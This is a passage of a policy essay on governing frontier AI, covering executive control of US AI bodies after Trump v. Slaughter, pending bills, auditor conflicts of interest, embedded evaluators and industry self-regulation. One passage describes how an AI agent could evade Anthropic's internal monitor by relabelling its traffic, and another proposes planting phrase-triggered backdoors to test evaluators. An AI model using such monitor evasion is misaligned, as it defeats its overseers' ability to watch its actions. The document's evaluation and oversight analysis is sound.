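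Ramzanali and Lenhart call this way of governing "presidential regulation", a term from the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who consider it less transparent, accountable and stable than statutes or ordinary rule-making. The Anthropic case supports their view on transparency. Lutnick said the company had dealt with the problem, but the government published no test results, so outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic made its models safer or negotiated well.

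However, the government acted quickly, and no American statute on frontier models would have let it do the same. An agency that had to consult and give reasons first might have needed months. To allow speed and keep the agency accountable, the law can let it act at once but require it to publish its reasons within, say, 30 days.

### Trump v. Slaughter

Congress used to be able to model a new regulator on the FTC, whose commissioners the president could remove only for cause. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in Trump v. Slaughter that this protection was unconstitutional. Trump had dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners in March 2025, telling them only that their service was "inconsistent with the Administration's priorities".

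Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) sets out the majority's reasoning. The Constitution gives all executive power to the president, so anyone else who uses that power must answer to the president, who must therefore be able to remove them. The FTC uses executive power because it makes binding rules, decides cases itself and sues in federal court. The Court overruled Humphrey's Executor, a 1935 decision that had allowed for-cause removal protection on the grounds that the FTC's work was not really executive.

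The ruling leaves room for an agency that "exercises no part of the executive power", but the Court defined that power to include carrying out any mandate from Congress against private parties. The ruling would almost certainly cover a body that could order a developer to withdraw a model, but it might not cover one that only tests models and reports on them. Congress therefore probably cannot both give a body power over developers and protect its head from dismissal.

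Even a body without powers might not get the protection. CAISI's director is subordinate to the commerce secretary, and earlier cases let Congress protect some subordinate officials who have limited duties and don't make policy, but the Court didn't say whether those cases still hold. Gillian Metzger, a Columbia law professor, told the ABA Journal that the ruling's language was broad enough to give the president direct control over nearly all federal employees, although other precedents still protect them.

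The Federal Reserve is the main exception. On the same day, the Court ruled five to four that Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook could stay in office while she challenges her dismissal, according to Ballotpedia. The Congressional Research Service reads this as upholding the governors' protection from removal, while the National Law Review considers the constitutional question still open. Either way, the exception depends on the central bank's distinct history, which a new AI regulator would not share.

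Congress can also require Senate confirmation of an agency's leaders, set a minimum number of members who must be present for a vote, or require more than a simple majority for a decision. If a commission has three members from the president's party and two from the other, and needs four votes to act, the president's party needs at least one vote from the other party.

But the president can dismiss both of them, and the commission could not act until the Senate confirmed replacements. That would suit a president who wanted no enforcement. The National Labor Relations Board had too few members to decide cases for most of 2025 because Trump had removed a member.

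Procedural rules look more reliable. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned Congress's power to set general procedures for agencies. A law could require an AI regulator to publish test results within a fixed time and explain why it blocked or cleared a model. The president could still replace the regulator's head, but the successor would have the same duties, and courts could enforce them. A duty to publish is therefore probably the most useful protection Congress can still give.

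Supporters of the ruling in Trump v. Slaughter think it increases accountability. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the power of removal keeps officials "accountable to the President, and the President to the people" (quoted in The Federalist's *In Landmark Ruling, Supreme Court Affirms That Presidents Run The Executive Branch*, 2026). Pacific Legal Foundation, which campaigns for limited government, made a similar argument to the Court: under Humphrey's Executor, voters who disliked what the FTC did had no one to vote out (summarised in its *Supreme Court rules for presidential removal power in Trump v. Slaughter*).

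That is a fair objection to independent agencies, but voters can judge a president only on what they can see, and they get one vote every four years on everything the government does. Justice Gorsuch, who agreed with the ruling, and Justice Sotomayor, who didn't, both suggested that Congress might not have given agencies such broad powers if it had known that presidents would control them.

The FTC has since moved closer to the White House. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is one of the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force who report to Trump and Wiles, according to CBS News.

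### What the pending bills would change

H.R. 9363, which the House Science Committee advanced on 25 June, would at least stop an administration from abolishing CAISI without Congress. But the 16 June version of the bill, House Science Committee's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), keeps the centre inside its parent institute and has the commerce secretary appoint its director, with no fixed term and no protection from dismissal.

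The bill would give the director three things that Fall lacked: a place in any interagency White House process on AI policy, the right to send assessments directly to the National Security Council, and the power to publish evaluations "as the Director determines appropriate". A White House order to stop publishing would then contradict the law, but the secretary could dismiss a director who ignored the order.

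The centre could not publish information from a developer without the developer's consent, and no federal, state or local government could use the information to regulate the developer's related activities. These protections would probably make developers more willing to share information. But if a developer's records showed that its safeguards didn't work, the centre could not give the records to a state regulator for enforcement.

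The director would have no power to regulate, and the centre's legal basis would expire after five years. The secretary could study whether to move the centre elsewhere in the department and give it more authority.

The other proposal, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), is a discussion draft from a Republican and a Democrat. Here too, the commerce secretary would appoint the director, and the section that sets up the centre does not protect the director from dismissal. But the centre would leave its parent institute and license the private auditors of frontier developers, which would make it much more like a regulator. The draft would also override state laws on AI development. Transformer reports that this went too far for most Democrats and all but ended the draft's chances in the current Congress.

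Some members of Congress would rather give the main job to another agency. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes a bipartisan bill, introduced on 10 November, that would require developers to submit their most powerful models to the NSA before release. The NSA would have 30 days to review each model and could extend the review by another 30. Developers would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations, but could release the model if the government missed the deadline. The bill goes much further than Trump's June order, which relies on voluntary access and explicitly rules out mandatory licensing.

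The NSA has expertise in cyberattacks and can handle secrets, but it belongs to the Defense Department and publishes little. A developer would probably find it harder to hide a weakness from the NSA than from CAISI, but the public would learn even less than it does now.

A Republican bill, the ROOT CAUSE Act, would create a board to investigate major cyber incidents, including those linked to AI. The board would have no power to regulate or enforce, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*. Congress might therefore still be able to protect the board's members from dismissal after *Trump v. Slaughter*.

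The November elections improved the prospects for AI legislation, but passing it still won't be easy. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. The current bills lapse in early January unless both chambers pass them first, so their sponsors will probably have to reintroduce them.

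Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so the Democrats would need four Republican votes. If Trump vetoed a bill and every member voted, they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives to override him. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects opportunities for bipartisan legislation but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

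Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, suggests putting money for CAISI into a bill that a president would find hard to veto, such as the annual defence bill. Trump might well sign a modest law on CAISI anyway, since he has asked for more money for it than H.R. 9363 would authorise. But a duty to publish would limit his control of CAISI, so Congress is more likely to need the defence bill to get that duty signed into law.

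### Safety and promotion in one agency

None of these bills would take CAISI out of the executive branch, and both H.R. 9363 and the Obernolte and Trahan draft would leave it in a department whose main job is to help American business. Two older cases show what can happen when a regulator has a second aim, and how much separating the two aims can achieve.

From 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted civilian nuclear power and licensed the reactors. In the mid-1960s a study it had commissioned estimated that the worst possible reactor accident could kill up to 45,000 people. The commission didn't publish the study, which came out only in 1973. In 1972, at public hearings on emergency cooling systems, some government researchers said they doubted the systems would work as the commission assumed.

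Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974. It gave licensing and safety to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and reactor development to an agency that later became part of the Energy Department. The new regulator took over the old one's staff and rules, so attitudes did not change immediately. After the accident at the Three Mile Island plant in 1979, a presidential commission found that some of the old promotional outlook had survived. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's members are now among the officials whose protection from dismissal is in doubt, according to Sotomayor's dissent in Slaughter.

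The Minerals Management Service had an even sharper conflict. It leased out the seabed for oil and gas, collected billions of dollars a year from the companies that drilled there, and inspected their rigs. In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 people and caused a huge oil spill. A month later the interior secretary ordered the agency to be split into three parts, for leasing, safety and revenue. A national commission concluded in 2011 that revenue had taken priority over safety.

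The agency also had too few inspectors, roughly 55 for about 3,000 facilities in the Gulf, so even officials with no interest in revenue would have missed a lot. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the restructured safety bureau still had long-standing weaknesses in its investigations and enforcement. A split seems to remove one reason for neglecting safety, but it doesn't supply expertise or change habits. Both splits also followed public failures that put pressure on everyone involved, so it is hard to tell how much of any later improvement came from the new structure.

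CAISI's conflict is milder than either of these, since it neither sells anything nor issues licences. But the Commerce Department's stated mission is to create the conditions for economic growth, and H.R. 9363 lists both American leadership in AI and measuring risks among the centre's tasks. These two aims conflict when the centre finds flaws in an American model, because a warning could cost the company sales, but not when it finds flaws in a Chinese one.

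Some lawmakers have considered moving the centre to the Energy, State or Defense Department, according to Transformer. The Energy Department has supercomputers and experience in national security. But it also has an agreement with AI companies on supercomputing, and it inherited the old Atomic Energy Commission's promotional functions, so the move might only replace one conflict of interest with another.

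The AI Office has a similar problem inside the European Commission. Some of its units promote AI, and the Commission, which would fine an American developer, also negotiates tariffs with the American government. In November 2025 US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told European ministers in Brussels that the United States could lower its tariffs on steel and aluminium if the EU changed its digital rules. Commission officials replied that the rules were not for sale.

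In September 2025, the Commission was about to fine Google in a competition case over its advertising business when, according to press reports, the trade commissioner objected because of the tariff talks. The Commission postponed the decision but fined Google €2.95 billion a few days later. A young office with its first AI case may find it harder to withstand such pressure than a competition department with decades of precedent.

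The EU treaties forbid the Commission from taking instructions from any government, but it can still weigh a fine against its own trade policy. The AI Act requires the national authorities that enforce it to act independently and impartially, but has no equivalent rule to protect the AI Office from the rest of the Commission. A separate EU agency would be further from the trade negotiators, though EU case law limits how much discretion the Commission can hand over to one. A simpler step would be to publish the Office's technical findings before the commissioners decide on a penalty, so that anyone could see whether trade had changed the outcome.

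### The case for staying close to government

CAISI's distance from politicians did not increase its influence in June. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department was a reason to move the centre's leaders closer to AI decision-making. Others told the Associated Press that closeness to Trump could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

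UK AISI's experience supports this argument. Its close ties to the rest of the government probably add to its influence, and it still publishes its research, so outsiders can compare much of what it finds with what the government does. CAISI is moving closer to the White House but cannot publish. UK AISI's position depends on the goodwill of the government of the day, because no statute protects its director or its right to publish.

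Elected governments also have a good claim to make some of these decisions themselves. Regulators can use tests to estimate how often a model helps someone attack a power station, but not to determine how much risk a country should accept in return for faster medical research. Reasonable people disagree about that, and voters can remove a government but not a panel of experts. Experts have interests too, and a regulator may be too cautious because the public will blame it for a disaster but rarely for delaying a useful product.

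This argument is much stronger for decisions about values than for findings of fact. A president may have the right to release a model despite a danger, but gains no democratic legitimacy by hiding the danger from voters.

German competition law separates the regulator's judgment from the politician's. The competition authority decides whether a merger would harm competition. If it blocks one, the economics minister can still allow it in the wider public interest, but has to give reasons publicly, and opponents can go to court. In 2016 the minister let the supermarket chain Edeka take over a rival, a deal that the authority had blocked. The head of the government's advisory commission on monopolies resigned in protest, and a court suspended the approval, partly because of doubts about the minister's impartiality.

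A frontier AI law could work the same way. The regulator would publish its finding and its order. A minister could overrule the order in writing but could not alter the finding. In urgent security cases, the minister could give the full reasons to a parliamentary committee in private and publish a summary.

Britain may have a chance to choose such a design. In September 2026 the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. Slaughter doesn't apply there, so Parliament could give the regulator both power over developers and a head whom ministers can remove only for cause. It could also keep UK AISI as an adviser close to ministers and require it to share its findings with the more independent regulator.

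## Can private evaluators or an industry-run body do the work?

A government that struggles to hire testers could leave the testing to private organisations, which can recruit faster and pay more. In many industries, the law already requires a company to hire an outside auditor, and the regulator reads the auditor's report. This creates a conflict of interest, because the company chooses the auditor, pays it and can replace it the next year.

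Even without bribes, an auditor may go easy on clients to keep their business. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, give the example of credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid these agencies to rate bundles of home loans, and a bank that didn't get the top grade from one agency could try another.

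### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to fix this comes from pollution control. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year field experiment with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, a court order there has required plants that could pollute heavily to submit a yearly audit. The auditor visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the plant's water and air, and reports to the plant and the regulator.

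Under the scheme's rules, auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years running, and could lose their certificate for a false report. But plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. Some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

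The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly moved about half of them to a new system for 2009 and 2010 and left the rest under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover a proper audit.
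- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also made surprise checks at plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 93 per cent of these plants met the legal limit for particles from boiler chimneys, but the repeat readings showed 59 per cent exceeding it. Auditors had placed 73 per cent of their particle readings just under the limit, where a plant passes without looking suspiciously clean. Across all pollutants, about 29 per cent of the old system's readings falsely showed compliance.

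The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more pollution at the plants in the new one. The improvement therefore came from the auditors' working terms, not from better auditors joining.

Plants in the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audit, their readings were 0.21 standard deviations lower, or about a fifth of the typical spread between readings. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. Duflo and colleagues' explanation is that an honest report put only the worst polluters at serious risk of punishment. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in more than 70 per cent of cases where a plant exceeded the limit more than tenfold, but in under 10 per cent of cases where the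 excess was less than half the limit.

The finding on pollution is less secure than the one on honesty. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of it, and capping the most extreme readings reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. The experiment also tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show which of them mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus had an effect of its own. Two years may be too short to tell whether auditors would eventually collude with the colleges that checked them.

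### From factories to AI models

Taking the choice of auditor away from the company would work for AI too, but assigning auditors at random would help less than in Gujarat, which had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. Only a few organisations can examine a frontier model properly, so a random draw would repeatedly pair the same evaluators with the same developers. Evaluators also need time to learn a developer's systems. For similar reasons, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning financial auditors to a client for more than a year.

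Paying evaluators from a central pool should be easy to adapt to AI. But the researchers raised the money for the Gujarat pool themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how companies behave when they have to fund it. The EU's levy on online platforms suggests that they would pay but also challenge the charge in court.

Repeat checks are the hardest part to copy. Competent laboratories usually get similar results from the same chimney, but competent teams testing the same model may not, because one may find a better prompt. A mismatch therefore wouldn't prove that the other team had cheated. A checker could rerun an evaluator's own tests on the same version of the model, which would expose invented results but not weak tests.

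A regulator could also plant a flaw and see whether the evaluator finds it. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical contract in which a supervisor secretly changes something and checks whether the agent reports it. For AI, the regulator might have someone train a model to misbehave in response to a particular phrase, then hand it over for a routine audit. Kalkar and colleagues recommend tests that evaluators can't tell from ordinary work, an idea they take from forensic laboratories.

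Random checks also work less well when there are few audits. If each plant has an independent one-in-five chance of being checked, an audit firm that falsifies its reports on ten plants has an 89 per cent chance that at least one of them will be checked. At the same rate, an AI evaluator that skews two reports a year would have only a 36 per cent chance. To raise that to about 89 per cent, a regulator would have to repeat most of the evaluations.

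The Gujarat plants cleaned up because the regulator could cut off their electricity. In the United States, CAISI cannot order an AI developer to do anything, so making audits more honest would probably change less there than in the EU.

### Who selects, pays, sees and acts

Four private arrangements are in use or under discussion for AI. The table compares them with the Gujarat experiment.

| Arrangement | Who selects the evaluator | Who pays | Who sees the full results | Who can act on them |
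|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat's new system | Researchers, at random | A central pool | The plant and the regulator | The regulator |
| Evaluator under contract to a developer | The developer | Usually the developer | The developer and the evaluator | The developer |
| Evaluator embedded in a developer | The developer | The developer, or the evaluator's donors | The developer and the evaluator | The developer's managers and board |
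| Licensed verification organisation, as Kalkar and colleagues propose | An independent fund administrator | Developers, through a compulsory fund | The developer and the licensing body, plus a regulator or court if needed | Regulators and courts |
| Self-regulatory organisation like FINRA, the US brokers' body | The organisation, which uses its own staff | Member companies, through fees | The organisation and the agency that supervises it | The organisation, subject to the agency's review |

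Evaluators today normally work by contract or invitation, on terms the developer sets. An evaluator that refuses the developer's money still isn't fully independent, because it needs the developer to invite it back. METR, for example, admitted that it worried about discouraging future invitations when it wrote up the Hugging Face attack.

### Evaluators inside the developer

An embedded evaluator works in the developer's offices and has roughly the same access as an employee. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his company to hosting such evaluators, and Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft have expressed general support.

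In the first trial, in March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. The monitor covered only traffic labelled as coming from Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. An agent could avoid the monitor by changing a single setting to relabel its traffic. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone who didn't know Anthropic's infrastructure. An outside tester who could only send prompts to a model would almost certainly have missed it.

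Charnock and colleagues want embedded evaluators to work continuously and publish detailed reports at least every three months. Developers could remove sensitive information, but not findings they merely disliked, and evaluators would say whether the cuts affected their conclusions. Serious unresolved concerns would go to the developer's board and, as the practice matures, to a government body as a last resort.

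These rules would largely address who sees the results, but the developer would still choose the evaluator. The paper also mentions that a contract could manage the developer's legal and reputational risk by letting the developer withdraw before the evaluator publishes anything. Such a clause would be worse than the ordinary power to replace an auditor, because the developer could use it after learning what the evaluator had found.

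The pledges are too recent to judge, and the early signs are mixed. Within a week of Amodei's promise, Anthropic announced a partnership on embedded evaluation with the consulting firm Accenture. Kalkar and colleagues cite this as an example of a developer commissioning and paying for its own evaluation, and report tension already over publishing the findings. In October Anthropic said it would give evaluators "enough access to meaningfully evaluate risks", which Kalkar and colleagues consider vague.

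Nuclear power offers a stricter model. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at power plants since the late 1970s, normally at least two at each site. Federal rules require the plant to give them an office and the same access as its regular employees, and forbid it to warn staff that an inspector is coming. Their position resembles an embedded evaluator's, except that the commission chooses and pays them, receives their reports and can shut down the reactor, and the plant's owner can't remove them.

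The commission limits a resident inspector to seven years at one site, up from five, to reduce the risk of cultural capture. A longer stay preserves the inspector's knowledge of the plant but allows more time for friendships to form, and neither limit comes from an experiment.

Rotating evaluators between AI developers would be harder than rotating inspectors between reactors. A reactor inspector carries few valuable secrets to the next site, but an evaluator who moved from Anthropic to OpenAI would know a great deal about a rival's methods. Charnock and colleagues suggest cooling-off periods to prevent this kind of transfer. If five developers each hosted two evaluators for two-year tours, and every evaluator then spent a year elsewhere, the scheme would need 15 people to fill 10 posts. That is feasible, but it would take a noticeable share of the world's qualified evaluators.

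Inspectors can miss problems even when they work on site. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a hole the size of a football into the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The damage had developed over several years while resident inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission were working at the plant. The Government Accountability Office concluded in 2004 that the commission should have caught it.

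### What the audit laws require

American states have started to regulate AI auditors, and Kalkar and colleagues summarise the new laws. California's SB 813, enacted in September 2026, lets organisations apply to the state's Government Operations Agency for designation as independent verification organisations. Applicants must show "expertise, independence, and documented methods", and they need the designation by 2028. A companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to join a state register by 2029. SB 813 doesn't require any developer to hire a verifier, so it doesn't create demand for audits.

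Illinois took the opposite approach. Its SB 315, enacted in July, requires large frontier developers, starting in 2028, to "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit" of their compliance with the law's safety section (quoted in Charnock and colleagues). That section also requires them to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

The word "retain" implies that the developer picks the auditor and pays it. The law requires auditors to be competent and financially independent of frontier companies, which presumably stops them from owning a stake in a client. But they would still want the client to hire them again the next year. Gujarat's old system was similar and also had sensible rules about who could be an auditor. Illinois doesn't specify an authority to approve auditors either, though a developer could choose an auditor that California has designated.

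Connecticut's HB 5222, passed in May, lets the state select up to five verification organisations for a pilot. A company that passes verification gets some evidential help if someone sues it, but this reward also gives companies more reason to look for a lenient verifier.

At the federal level, Obernolte and Trahan's draft Great American AI Act would have CAISI license verification organisations to audit frontier developers twice a year. The draft defines a frontier developer as a company with more than $50 million in yearly revenue that has trained, or started training, a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The auditors would check whether the developer complied with the law and had adequate safeguards.

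The draft's test of adequacy is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A catastrophe here means death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion of damage, from causes such as a model's help with a biological weapon. A private auditor applying this test would have to make a value judgement that an elected government has a better claim to make. Kalkar and colleagues prefer a narrower role for auditors, in which lawmakers decide which risks matter and auditors provide evidence to regulators and courts.

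The draft would also protect verification organisations from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct. An auditor could then publish a damaging report without fear of being sued by the developer. But people harmed by a dangerous model would probably also be unable to sue an auditor that had carelessly approved it.

The FRONTIER AI Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July, would also require assessments every six months, by organisations licensed through the Commerce Department.

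### A compulsory fund for audits

None of these laws and bills appears to copy the central feature of the Gujarat experiment, an outside body that both assigns and pays the auditor. Kalkar and colleagues propose such a body in their November 2026 paper. A law would make companies prepay evaluation fees into a common fund, with larger fees for more complex work and a sliding scale for smaller firms. An administrator would run the fund under the body that licenses auditors, but with separate governance in which neither developers nor auditors would have a role. A public authority would approve the fund's budget and fees, and an outside accountant would audit it every year.

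To get an assignment, a verification organisation would submit a plan listing the tests it wanted to run and the access it needed. An allocation committee would first reject plans that were technically weak or insecure, and only then compare prices. If several organisations qualified, the committee would rotate the work among them or hold a competition. The developer could object to the choice if it documented a conflict of interest or a missing qualification, but it couldn't choose a replacement.

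The administrator would pay the evaluator as it completed agreed stages of the work, whatever the result. It would also keep a reserve for repeating tests and investigating incidents, and neither the companies nor the original evaluator could block its use. The licensing body would review a mix of randomly chosen audits, high-stakes audits and those that attracted credible complaints. An evaluator with poor reviews would lose future work and, in serious cases, its licence.

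This would remove most of the incentive to please the developer, but it would do less to encourage good work. In Gujarat, auditors earned more if an independent measurement agreed with theirs. Under this arrangement, an evaluator that faithfully carries out an unimaginative plan gets its full fee, and only the later reviews can penalise it. An accuracy bonus would be better in principle, but it needs a reliable measure of accuracy, which AI testing mostly lacks.

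The main precedent that Kalkar and colleagues cite, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, is also weaker than it looks. Compulsory fees fund the board, which inspects American accounting firms, but companies still choose and pay their own auditors. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority is a closer match because it can appoint an expert to review a financial firm and make the firm pay.

The British method may suit frontier AI better than a new fund. Kalkar and colleagues want verification to cover thousands of businesses that use AI as well as the developers, and many of the institutions in their plan don't exist yet. If only a handful of developers need audits, a regulator could choose each evaluator and bill the developer. Some of the group work for organisations that promote or carry out independent evaluation, so they may see more need for a large system than others would.

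### A FINRA for frontier AI

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private, non-profit organisation that regulates American brokers. It writes rules, inspects firms, and can fine or expel them. The firms fund it through fees. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approves its rules and can overturn its penalties.

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body for AI. Eastland and Cook reported that a board of independent technical experts would review models, and the industry would pay for staff and computing. The body would work with government agencies and national laboratories on tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, under federal oversight. Nadella, Altman and Musk praised the idea.

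According to the same report, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an AI regulator that would report to the SEC. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing it, and President Trump had not yet seen it. The plan left open how the regulator would be funded, what tests it would run and the SEC's exact role. Neither proposal had become law by early December, and the administration's main public step since then has been a voluntary agreement with the companies.

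The case for such a body is reasonable. It could pay testers far more than a federal agency can, and it could change a test without months of formal rule-making. Anthropic and OpenAI both complained that the government's interventions in June were excessive for the problems officials had found. A standing body with published tests would at least make such decisions less improvised, and developers would know what to expect.

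Bessent's plan would give technology companies and Wall Street a larger part in setting safety standards. The obvious objection is that the technology industry would help write its own rules. The two industries might balance each other on cybersecurity, because banks would be among the first targets of an AI-assisted attack and have good reason to want secure models, but neither would have the same commercial reason to worry about biological weapons.

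Hassabis's independent experts are a partial answer, but they would come from a small professional community. Kalkar and colleagues cite research by the Center for Democracy & Technology, a campaign group, which found that many evaluators share social circles and ways of thinking with developers' staff. Experts with no financial ties to the industry could still accept its assumptions without question.

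FINRA's record is mixed. In *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, Egan, Matvos and Seru (2019) used its public database to track about 1.2 million American financial advisers from 2005 to 2015. About 7 per cent had a record of misconduct, and past offenders were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. About half of those caught lost their jobs, but 44 per cent of these found another in the industry within a year. FINRA deserves credit for the disclosure rules that made the study possible, but many repeat offenders stayed in business.

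FINRA has also missed large frauds. A review it commissioned found that its staff received warnings from at least five sources between 2003 and 2005 about Allen Stanford, whose fraud eventually reached about $7 billion. The staff did not investigate fully, partly because they doubted that his offshore products fell under their authority. The SEC's inspector general found that some SEC officials had suspected Stanford since 1997. Because a government agency with more power did no better, the case is poor evidence that industry funding was to blame.

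FINRA oversees more than 3,000 firms, so it doesn't depend on any one of them. An AI equivalent with five members would depend on each for money, access and staff, and might find it very hard to expel one. Even FINRA probably can't expel a firm before the SEC has had a chance to review the decision, according to a 2024 federal appeals court ruling.

The nuclear industry's experience suggests that an industry body with few members can still be useful if a regulator backs it. After the Three Mile Island accident, American utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees writes that the institute criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty.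 The institute then pressed the utility's board directly, and the company's top managers left.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and Trump said he would name someone to oversee it.

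The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". Kalkar and colleagues treat it as an endorsement of self-regulation, in which companies choose and pay their own evaluators, and fear that it will devalue independent verification. The accord does add to the September pledges, because Google, Meta and xAI had not made the same commitment to outside scrutiny as Anthropic and OpenAI. But a company could replace its auditor after a critical report without breaking any law, and the government could not penalize it.

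## Does a small, well-resourced, independent body outperform a large, weak one?

Nobody has compared a small, strong AI regulator with a large, weak one, because too few AI regulators exist. The closest evidence, from banking, car emissions and data protection, suggests that skill, incentives and the power to act matter more than headcount, though a body can also be too small for its job.

### Why counting disasters fails

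Serious AI disasters are too rare for us to compare two regulators by counting the disasters each fails to prevent. Suppose the chance of a disaster is 2 per cent a year under a weak regulator and 1 per cent under a strong one. Even over fifty years, there would be an average of only one disaster under the weak regulator and 0.5 under the strong one.

The strong regulator has halved the risk, but the record may not show it. There is a 36 per cent chance that the weak regulator's country has no disaster in fifty years, and a 39 per cent chance that the strong regulator's country has at least one. The weak regulator has the worse record only 47 per cent of the time, the two tie 35 per cent of the time, and the strong regulator has the worse record the remaining 18 per cent of the time.

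By the usual statistical standards, it would take about 2,300 years of records from each country to tell the two regulators apart reliably.

### Measures that respond sooner

Four other measures would show a difference within a few years, though each can mislead.

| Measure | How to count it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of known faults found | Plant flaws in test models, or check whether the regulator had already reported faults that surfaced after release | A body that raises the alarm about everything finds every fault |
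| Time from incident to action | Days from the start of an incident to a warning, order or fix | A body can act quickly by acting carelessly |
| Developer claims reproduced | Rerun a sample of developers' published safety tests and see how many results hold up | Developers can limit themselves to claims that are easy to confirm |
| Releases changed | Releases that a developer delayed, altered or withdrew because of a documented finding | The count falls if developers start fixing faults before the regulator looks |

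Planted faults are probably the best of these for comparing technical skill. If one body finds 60 per cent of faults and another finds 30 per cent, testing each on just over 40 planted faults would usually reveal the difference. Each body also has to count its false alarms, so that it can't score well by calling every model dangerous.

The time from incident to action is a more useful measure if it is split into the time an agency takes to learn of the incident and the time it then takes to act. In the Medicare case, Services Australia took the portal offline 88 days after the breach but only four days after its staff found OpenAI's email. The agency responded fairly quickly, and most of the delay occurred because no system was in place to alert it sooner.

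The number of releases changed is the closest of the four to what the public cares about, but the reasons for the changes matter. The US government intervened in two companies' releases in 2026 but published no findings to justify the interventions, so they wouldn't count.

### Scoring what policies say

*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, published in August 2026, scores what a country's official documents provide, using 25 criteria in five categories: safety, feasibility, scope, individual rights, and economic and social benefits. Each criterion has several parts, which an evaluator scores from 1 (no provision found) to 5 (a fully specified provision), citing the supporting text.

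For example, the paper scores legal force alone. The EU AI Act and South Korea's AI law each get a 5 because they are binding, while Singapore's detailed guidance gets a 2 because it is voluntary. The paper notes that these scores don't measure enforcement or practical influence, and that the method can underrate informal rules that companies obey anyway, as they seem to do in Japan.

The total score is a poor guide to how strong a regulator is. "Institutional capacity and authority" is one of six equally weighted criteria in one of five equally weighted categories, so it makes up a thirtieth of the total. Raising a country's score on this criterion from 1 to 5 would add 0.13 points to its total, which is also out of 5. The paper tells readers to start with the category and criterion scores rather than the total.

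Secrecy can also help a country's score. If an evaluator can't determine whether a provision exists, the framework leaves that item out and gives more weight to the others. A government that hides its regulator's budget could therefore score better than one that discloses that its regulator has no stable funding. However, the evaluator has to report how many items went unscored.

Nobody has yet published scores for a full set of national policies. The paper suggests that later studies compare such scores with enforcement records and incident data. If high-scoring countries also found more planted faults and acted on them sooner, that would be good reason to trust the framework as a forecast. For now the framework shows only what a regulator is supposed to have, so the four measures above would be needed to assess what it does.

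### A three-factor model

A simple model shows how the features of a regulator combine. Let its effect be the share of all dangerous faults in new models that developers fix because of the regulator. This depends on how many releases it examines, how many of the faults in those releases it finds, and how many of its findings lead to a fix:

effect = share of releases covered × share of faults found × share acted on

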